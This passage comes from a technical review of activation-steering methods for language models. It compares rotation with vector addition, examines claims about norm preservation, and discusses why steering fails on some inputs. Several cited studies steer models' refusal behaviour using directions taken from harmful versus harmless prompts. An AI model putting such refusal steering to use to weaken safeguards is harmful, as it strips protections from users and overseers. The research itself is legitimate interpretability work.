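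Their other argument concerns effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a set of activations occupies. Both rotation and addition reduce it. When the reduction was about 50, ungated rotation reached a multiple-choice accuracy 8 to 10 percentage points higher than addition did. But rotating by a constant fraction turns tokens that point away from the steering vector further than those already close to it, whereas adding with a constant coefficient distributes strength across tokens differently. The comparison therefore changes both the norm and the strength at each token.

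### Selective Steering

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) returns to the fixed plane of Angular Steering but rotates only at certain layers. At each layer, Dang and Ngo project the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts onto the feature direction. They steer the layer only if the two projections have opposite signs. They argue that the model represents the feature clearly only where the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero.

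The rule selects a layer when the two classes' average projections fall on opposite sides of zero, however far apart they are. It therefore includes a layer with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 but excludes one with averages of 9 and 2, even though the classes are much farther apart there.

Their rotation also turns the in-plane part of every activation by the same offset, while Angular Steering moves it to the same target angle. With an offset of 100 degrees, activations at 20 and 50 degrees end at 120 and 150 degrees, so they stay 30 degrees apart. With a target angle of 100 degrees, both would end at 100.

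Dang and Ngo tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Perplexity often crossed their threshold for unstable text with both versions of Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models, but never did with Selective Steering at any angle. The table gives accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, with each method set to the angle that changed refusal most.

| Model | Unsteered | Angular, no mask | Angular, adaptive | Selective |
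|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |

Selective Steering also changed refusal at least as strongly as Angular Steering in most of these models. To see how much the choice of layers contributed, Dang and Ngo applied their rotation to a random half of the layers, the first half, the second half, and all of them. In the three models they tested, none of these variants worked nearly as well as rotating only the layers that Selective Steering selects. Since every variant preserved the norm, the choice of layers must explain the difference. However, they used the angle that worked best for the selected layers, which put the other variants at a disadvantage.

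Some of the comparison figures may be unreliable. Dang and Ngo report the same scores for vector addition and unmasked Angular Steering on all four refusal measures in all eight models. Two different edits are unlikely to match so exactly, so the two baselines may have been the same operation in practice. Dang and Ngo also report that with unmasked Angular Steering, Gemma 2 9B's output was almost entirely repetition and it gave no correct answers on any benchmark. But Vu and Nguyen found that their models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent without the mask, so the two groups probably implemented the method differently.

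### Does Angular Steering preserve the norm?

Dang and Ngo attribute the breakdown of small models partly to changes in the activation norm. They claim that Angular Steering's formula changes the norm for general angles, which pushes activations outside their usual range. Their proof considers a target angle of 0 degrees, where they expect the formula to leave the activation unchanged. They show that the formula changes the activation unless its in-plane part already points along the feature, and conclude that the norm must have changed too.

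The conclusion doesn't follow, because two different vectors can have the same length. In the earlier example, a target angle of 0 degrees changes the plane coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0), but the norm is 13 before and after. The same is true for every activation and every target angle. The part outside the plane is perpendicular to the part inside it, and the formula gives the new in-plane part the length of the old one:

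$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_P \rVert^2 + \lVert h_P \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The published method preserves the activation's norm even with the adaptive mask, which either applies the whole formula or leaves the activation unchanged. Vu and Nguyen's published pseudocode uses the same length. A bug in a particular implementation could still change the norm.

The misunderstanding seems to come from different definitions of the angle. In Angular Steering, the angle specifies the direction to rotate to, and 0 degrees is the feature axis. Selective Steering instead uses the angle to specify how far to rotate, so 0 degrees leaves the activation unchanged.

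The same confusion affects the experiment that Dang and Ngo present as evidence. They applied both formulas at the same selected layers with the same number for the angle. Their own rotation changed the models' behaviour strongly and Angular Steering's formula hardly at all, which they attribute to the norm. But the same number produces different edits. For an activation with plane coordinates (3, 4), which lies at 53.1 degrees, a setting of 200 degrees gives these results:

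| Formula | Final angle in the plane | Plane coordinates | Norm with a remainder of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering, target of 200° | 200° | (−4.70, −1.71) | 13 |
| Selective Steering, offset of 200° | 253.1° | (−1.45, −4.78) | 13 |

Dang and Ngo had also chosen the angle to maximize the effect of their own rotation. The experiment therefore shows that an angle tuned as an offset doesn't work as a target angle. It provides no evidence about the norm, because both formulas preserve it. A fair test would tune the angle separately for each formula. It could also show whether keeping the differences in angle between activations, where the two methods do differ, is an advantage.

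### Several attributes at once

Rotation becomes harder when a researcher steers several attributes at once, such as caution and brevity. Their directions can overlap or oppose each other, so a second rotation can undo part of the first. Adding steering vectors has the same problem. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone in Llama 3.2 3B. Vectors for different personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest would dominate an unscaled sum.

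ORBIT makes a single rotation for all attributes. It constructs a plane for each attribute, much as Angular Steering does, and merges the planes into one joint subspace. For each token, it measures the activation's component along every attribute direction and weights each attribute by the size of its component if that component is negative, or by zero otherwise. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along the weighted sum of the attribute directions. If no component is negative, no attribute needs correction, and ORBIT leaves the activation unchanged.

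Suppose two attribute directions are perpendicular and the in-subspace part of an activation has components of −3 and −4 along them. The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). The in-subspace part has a length of 5, so rotating it to the target direction gives (3, 4). Both components are now positive, and the attribute that was further off received the larger correction.

Like Angular Steering, ORBIT edits the normalized copy before every attention and MLP block. Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on three models from the Llama and Qwen families, using two benchmarks with five attributes each. They steered toward every combination of up to three attributes within each benchmark, and GPT-4o mini rated the responses. They report stronger, more balanced steering and more coherent text than with the training-free alternatives.

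The ceiling applies here too, since the rotation can only redirect what already lies in the joint subspace. For attributes with a weak signal, Ghasemi and colleagues therefore offer an optional boost that adds a small vector inside the subspace after the rotation. The boost can lift an activation above the ceiling, but it brings back a coefficient to tune and lets the norm change.

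## Whether keeping the norm fixed makes steering more reliable

Supporters of norm-preserving steering expect it to change a model's behaviour as much as addition does, with less damage to the text. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Blocks read only the direction of an activation, because a normalization layer removes its length first.
2. Models encode concepts in the direction of activations, so steering has no need to change the norm.
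3. Addition gives activations norms that the model did not meet in training, and this damages the output.
4. An edit that changes the direction and keeps the norm therefore gives safer control.

In a blog post on their study, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out that earlier work on rotation relied on this argument without checking whether exact norm preservation is necessary. Their experiments include edits that differ only in the norm, which is uncommon in comparisons between published methods.

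### Direction and the next block

In a pre-norm model, every block's input depends only on the activation's direction, because normalization is scale-invariant. This weakens the claim that changing the norm causes damage. The next normalization layer removes the activation's length, so lengthening the activation can't give the next block an unusual input. Any harm from a changed norm must arise later, when blocks add their outputs to a residual stream of the wrong length.

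This reasoning does not apply to Angular Steering, which edits the normalized copy of the residual stream. Aparin and Gaintseva edited the raw stream, so their results do not cover that case.

The claim about unfamiliar norms also depends on norms usually staying within a narrow range. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the last token's norm in four models, found coefficients of variation between 2.5% and 7.3%, and therefore treats activations as points on a sphere. Norms vary far more than this in Gemma and across the positions of a prompt. But rotation does not require all tokens to lie on the same sphere, because it keeps each token's own norm.

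Even when the norm isn't kept fixed, adding a moderate steering vector barely moves it outside its usual range. At a relative strength of 0.5, a perpendicular steering vector increases the activation's norm by 12%, about one standard deviation of the norms of generated tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At a relative strength of 1, the increase is 41%, more than three standard deviations.

Dang and Ngo claim that a changed norm itself disrupts the output, but their comparison can't support this because both formulas in it preserve the norm.

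### Probes for concepts in direction and in norm

Aparin and Gaintseva tested where models encode concepts by training linear probes on three versions of the same activations: the raw activation, the activation scaled to length 1, and the norm alone. They used seven models and four datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the models, where chance is 50%.

| Dataset | Raw activation | Scaled to length 1 | Norm alone |
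|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Scaling activations to length 1 changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%. The pattern also holds in Gemma 2 9B, where norms vary widely, although its probes were generally weak. On TruthfulQA, the Gemma probe reached only 57.6% with the raw activation, so there was little information for normalization to remove.

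A linear probe on the norm alone can only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that makes the norm either unusually large or unusually small. The probes still support the claim that these concepts lie in the direction, subject to that limitation. They do not show that changing the norm is harmless, because the norm can affect how well the model works without containing information about truthfulness or sentiment.

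### Six ways to apply the same vector

The steering experiments used the same seven models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B. Aparin and Gaintseva computed one steering vector per dataset as a difference of means over 256 pairs of positive and negative completions. They applied it to the residual stream at 75% of the model's depth, at every token position. All six methods used the same vector and moved each activation within the plane spanned by the activation and the vector.

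| Method | What each token receives | Norm | Concept score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | The same added vector | Changes | Varies between tokens |
| Renormalized addition | The same added vector, then its original norm | Kept | Varies between tokens |
| Score-matched addition | A coefficient solved for the target score | Changes | Equal for all tokens |
| Score-matched rotation | A rotation to the target score | Kept | Equal for all tokens |
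| Fixed-angle rotation | A rotation by the same angle | Kept | Varies between tokens |
| Norm-scaled rotation | A rotation to the target score, then a fixed multiplier | Multiplied | Equal for all tokens |

Aparin and Gaintseva call score-matched rotation "Spherical Steering". Unlike the method that You and colleagues published, it has no gate and brings every token to the same score.

The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For plain addition, renormalized addition and fixed-angle rotation, a binary search found the single coefficient or angle that brought the average score to each target. Matching the scores this way puts the methods on a common scale, which is needed because their raw coefficients are not directly comparable.

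The researchers measured the intended effect as multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, the share of positive continuations for the two sentiment datasets, and the share of non-toxic continuations for CivilComments. To measure damage, they computed perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. They report perplexity divided by that of the unsteered model.

### Two comparisons with different results

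Plain and renormalized addition give each token the same direction and differ only in the norm. They had similar task performance and perplexity at all target scores in the paper's results. However, Aparin and Gaintseva write in their blog post that renormalizing worsens the quality of generated text. Restoring the norm did not make plain addition more stable in either account.

Score-matched addition and score-matched rotation also give each token the same direction, but here the norm affected the results. The two methods were close at low target scores. At high target scores, rotation had far higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than addition, while the task metrics stayed comparable on average. This is the opposite of what the argument for norm preservation predicts, since rotation is the method that keeps the norm fixed.

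Fixed-angle rotation is another counterexample. Like renormalized addition, it keeps the norm fixed, but its perplexity was much higher at high target scores. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how each method distributes steering strength among tokens.

They also tested whether the norm and the concept score together determine the damage. Starting from score-matched rotation, they kept both fixed and turned the activation's remaining content by a small angle towards another direction. Turning it by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and by 0.2 radians, 22% to 23%. The increase was largest, 32% to 43%, when they turned the content towards directions in which activations vary most. These last averages cover only two combinations, but the test shows that two edits with the same norm and concept score can do different amounts of damage.

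The disagreement between the two main comparisons is hard to explain. For generated tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, norms vary by only 11% to 16%, so plain addition with an average score of 0.7 should resemble score-matched addition for most of these tokens. If the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, both edits lengthen it by a factor of about 1.40. If the larger norm protects the output in one comparison, it should therefore also do so in the other.

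### Scaling the norm at a fixed concept score

The norm-scaling test isolates the norm. With $t$ for the target score, $r$ for the original norm and $u$ for the direction of the remaining content, Aparin and Gaintseva set

$$h' = \beta r\left(t\,\hat{v} + \sqrt{1-t^2}\,u\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a norm factor. At $\beta = 1$ this is score-matched rotation. Other values change the length without changing the direction. The table gives the average perplexity ratio for each norm factor and the average change in the task metric, in percentage points, for two of them.

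| Target score | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and the largest norm factor was best in every fold. The task metric differed by at most 2.5 points between norm factors. For Llama 3.1 70B alone, the perplexity ratio fell from 453 to 282.

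The improvement is real, but the text is still badly degraded. A model with 83.5 times its usual perplexity is no more usable in practice than one with 151.8 times. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so these ratios correspond to cross-entropies about 4.4 and 5.0 above the unsteered level. The longer norm therefore removes about 12% of the increase in cross-entropy.

At a target score of 0.3, where perplexity is still moderate, the norm factor makes almost no difference. Raising the target to 0.5 at the original norm adds 0.7 points to the task metric but more than quadruples perplexity. Choosing a lower target therefore helps far more than adjusting the norm.

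The largest norm factor tested was 1.2, so the best factor at high targets may be larger. At a target of 0.7, score-matched addition multiplies the norm by about 1.40 for tokens that start perpendicular to the vector. Its perplexity is lower than rotation's, which continues the trend in the table.

### Representational capacity or resistance to later writes

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a token's norm partly determines its representational capacity. Under this hypothesis, when a strong rotation keeps the norm fixed, the steered concept takes up much of the activation and leaves less room for the information the model needs to write fluent text. A larger norm would make more room. In the blog post, they present this as one possible interpretation.

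The architecture offers a simpler explanation. Later writes turn a long stream less than a short one, so lengthening the stream reduces the influence of everything that later blocks add. Let $w_k$ stand for the later writes at a position. The stream before the final normalization layer is then

$$\beta h' + \sum_k w_k = \beta\left(h' + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\right)$$

with $h'$ now standing for the steered activation at its original norm. The final normalization layer cancels the factor in front of the bracket, and so does every normalization layer on the way there. Apart from epsilon, multiplying the stream by 1.2 has exactly the same effect as leaving its length alone and dividing every later write by 1.2. This holds for all seven models, including Gemma 2, provided that the division applies to what each block finally adds to the stream.

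These models therefore cannot have a capacity that depends on the norm alone. If a researcher raised the norm by 20% and also enlarged every later write by 20%, the model's output would not change. The capacity explanation can hold only in a weaker form, in which strong steering at a fixed norm shrinks the original content and later writes of ordinary size then outweigh it.

In one example, an activation of norm 100 starts perpendicular to the steering vector, and the edit brings it to a score of 0.7. The later writes then add up to a vector of length 100, perpendicular to everything else. The table gives each part's length as a fraction of the stream's norm at the final normalization layer.

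| Edit | Original content | Steering vector | Later writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Score-matched rotation | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| The same with a norm factor of 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Score-matched addition | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

A larger norm increases the share of both the original content and the steering vector, and reduces the share of what later layers write. In an unsteered model, this should make predictions worse, because the last quarter of the layers helps to compute them. The norm-scaling results fit this at the lowest target score, where perplexity rises slightly with the norm factor. At target scores of 0.5 and 0.7, perplexity falls as the norm factor rises. This may be because blocks respond badly to a strongly steered input and write unsuitable vectors, so reducing their influence helps.

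A researcher could distinguish this reading from the weaker capacity explanation by replaying later writes. They would first run the unsteered model on a passage and store every write after the steering layer. They would then steer at a target score of 0.7 and replace the new writes with the stored ones, once with a norm factor of 1.0 and once with 1.2.

If the damage comes from later writes outweighing the compressed original content, the longer norm should still reduce perplexity. If the damage comes from unsuitable writes, the longer norm's advantage should disappear or reverse, because the stored writes are the model's normal ones and shrinking them would do harm. Aparin and Gaintseva did not run this test.

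### Why plain addition might not benefit from a longer norm

Under both explanations, plain addition should clearly outperform renormalized addition at high target scores. This gap could be missing because the actual steering strength differed on the test passages. Aparin and Gaintseva matched the average score on their evaluation activations but measured perplexity on separate Wikipedia text. Suppose the evaluation activations have a norm of 100, so that a coefficient of 98 gives a score of 0.7. On passages where activations have a norm of 150, the same coefficient gives a score of only 0.55 and lengthens the activation by a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.40. Score-matched methods would still reach 0.7 there. Recording the achieved scores on the Wikipedia passages would show whether this happened.

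The first token of each passage may also matter. In Llama and Qwen models it has a very large norm and acts as an attention sink, a position that attention heads attend to when nothing else is relevant. If ordinary tokens have a norm of 10 and the first token a norm of 1,000, a coefficient of 9.8 brings the ordinary tokens to a score of 0.7 but turns the first token by less than 1 degree. Score-matched methods turn it by 44 degrees.

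Turning the first token by such a large angle could disrupt the attention sink. Heads would then attend to other tokens and write larger, unsuitable vectors into the residual stream, which would turn a stream with a small norm more than one with a large norm. The norm would therefore matter under the score-matched methods and much less under the two fixed additions, which leave the attention sink nearly intact. This could also explain why fixed-angle rotation did more damage than renormalized addition, since fixed-angle rotation also turns the first token by the full angle.

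Neither of these reasons has experimental support yet. The one about the first token is easy to check by repeating the comparisons with the first few tokens unedited. That reason may not apply to Gemma, whose norms follow a different pattern.

### How far the results reach

All the comparisons use one layer per model, and the best combination of angle and norm may differ at other depths. A higher norm makes it harder for later layers to change the residual stream's direction, but fewer layers remain near the output, so the benefit should be smaller there. The study also uses only difference-of-means vectors. Its four datasets cover three concepts, since two of them concern the sentiment of film reviews.

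The results come from one random seed and two splits of the data, called folds. With 300 MMLU questions, sampling error alone is close to 3 percentage points for a model that answers 60% correctly, so small losses of capability could go unnoticed. The paper reports how often each norm factor was best out of 70 folds, but seven models, four datasets and two folds make 56, and it does not explain the difference. The differences of about one point in task performance could depend on these details, but the large effects on perplexity at high target scores probably don't.

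### Rotation and addition as published

Dalili and colleagues compared the complete published methods on Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the perplexity of text generated while steering away from toxicity, and the share of true answers on TruthfulQA multiplied by the share of informative answers. "Spherical" refers to the gated method of You and colleagues.

| Model | Perplexity: unsteered | Addition | Spherical | True × informative: unsteered | Addition | Spherical |
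|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 | 29.1% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 36.9% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 43.0% | 61.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 64.8% | 67.7% | 61.4% |

Spherical Steering had higher perplexity than addition in three of the four models, most clearly in Qwen. It produced more true answers than addition in all four, but fewer informative ones. In Llama, for example, 86.9% of answers were true and 76.0% informative, compared with 68.1% and 92.6% under addition.

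The methods ran at different strengths, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the norm. In Falcon, for instance, addition had high perplexity but also reduced toxicity the most. The figures do show that a method can preserve the norm exactly and still produce worse text than addition.

COBRAS, the new method that Dalili and colleagues propose, also keeps the norm fixed. It computes a separate direction for each activation from nearby examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and it steers less when the prompt is unlike those examples. It had the highest combined truthfulness score in all four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, replacing its spherical geometry with Euclidean geometry lowered performance. This favours working on the sphere, but the replacement also changes how the method measures distances and chooses directions.

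### The choice of direction

Rotation still depends on a steering vector that the researcher has to find. The probe results suggest one way to get it, since a probe's weight vector is itself a direction that detects the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that detects a concept best is also the one that steers best. They constructed a continuous family of directions:

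$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. A small $\lambda$ adjusts the direction for this variation, making it a better detector. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To make the comparison fair, they held the side effect equal across directions, measuring it as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. In the main experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector was never the best steering direction, and the directions that steered best were always closer to the difference of means. This separation between detection and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

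For truthfulness, a direction near the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Much of this loss is explained by Sadeghi and Becker's first-order calculation, which assumes that only the part of the push along the difference of means changes behaviour. The detecting directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. With the side effect held fixed, the push along them can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is not enough to compensate.

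Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with a gated rotation. In the four cases where rotation reached the required side effect, the best detector again differed from the best steering direction, so researchers still need to test a direction's effect on behaviour when they steer by rotation. The probes on unit-length activations can show that a concept is easy to read from an activation's direction, but not that the direction used to read it is a good one to steer towards.

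The best steering direction was less stable than the separation. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. When the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

A good direction can still work on one prompt and fail on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons:

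- The edit may push activations outside their usual region or alter other features that overlap with the vector.
- A single fixed vector may be too simple to describe the change that the model needs.
- The necessary strength may differ between inputs.
- The geometry of the activations may change with the context.

Preserving the norm addresses only part of the first reason. A rotated activation has a typical norm but may point in a direction that the model never produces, and rotation can change overlapping features just as addition does. Solving for a target concept score gives every token the same score, but the researcher still has to determine which score each input needs.

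Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric account of the differences between inputs. They define each prompt's ideal direction as the difference between its activation with an instruction to express the concept and its activation without that instruction. A general steering vector, averaged over many prompts, has one part along this direction and another perpendicular to it.

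According to the hypothesis, the perpendicular part can help or hinder the concept depending on where it points, and the helpful region differs between prompts. The hypothesis is named after the cylinder this picture gives around each prompt's own direction. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Different mixtures of concepts can therefore produce the same difference vector, so it is impossible to tell from that vector alone which perpendicular directions will help.

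Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They then tested whether prompts with similar difference vectors respond to steering at similar strengths. The correlation they report for Gemma was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

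This result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove that the outcome is unpredictable. The researchers compared difference vectors by cosine similarity alone, and a more detailed comparison might find a pattern. They also measured each prompt's response as the first strength at which a judge model detected the concept, which may be noisy.

The steering experiments used addition, so applying their results to rotation is an inference. Rotation towards a fixed steering vector still brings in the vector's perpendicular part, because the vector is the same for every prompt. Restoring the norm rescales the result but leaves the proportion of that part unchanged. If the hypothesis is correct, some prompts will resist rotation as they resist addition.

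*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* sorts failed prompts into four groups by their geometry. In the most common group, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation points away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. A rotation could bring the activation to any chosen score, but it would not give the model a concept it lacks. Another 10% to 27% of failures occur where small changes to the activation have large and erratic effects on later computation. Rotation also changes the activation's direction, so it offers no obvious protection against these failures.

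The model's certainty also affects the outcome. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards answering "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions, with a strength proportional to each token's norm. They compared two groups of wrong answers, those the model rarely repeated when asked again and those it repeated almost every time. The table shows how much the share of "I don't know" answers rose in each group, in percentage points.

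| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Steering changed few of the confident errors, which are the ones a researcher would most like to correct. The steering vector and relative strength were the same for both kinds of error, so neither can explain the difference.

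Some failures also come from steering inputs that don't need it. Dalili and colleagues added a gate to four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including addition and Spherical Steering. The gate weakens the edit when a prompt's activation lies far from the examples of undesired behaviour. With the gate, accuracy on school mathematics and MMLU returned close to the unsteered level for all four methods, whether or not they preserved the norm. The combined truthfulness score fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points compared with the ungated versions.
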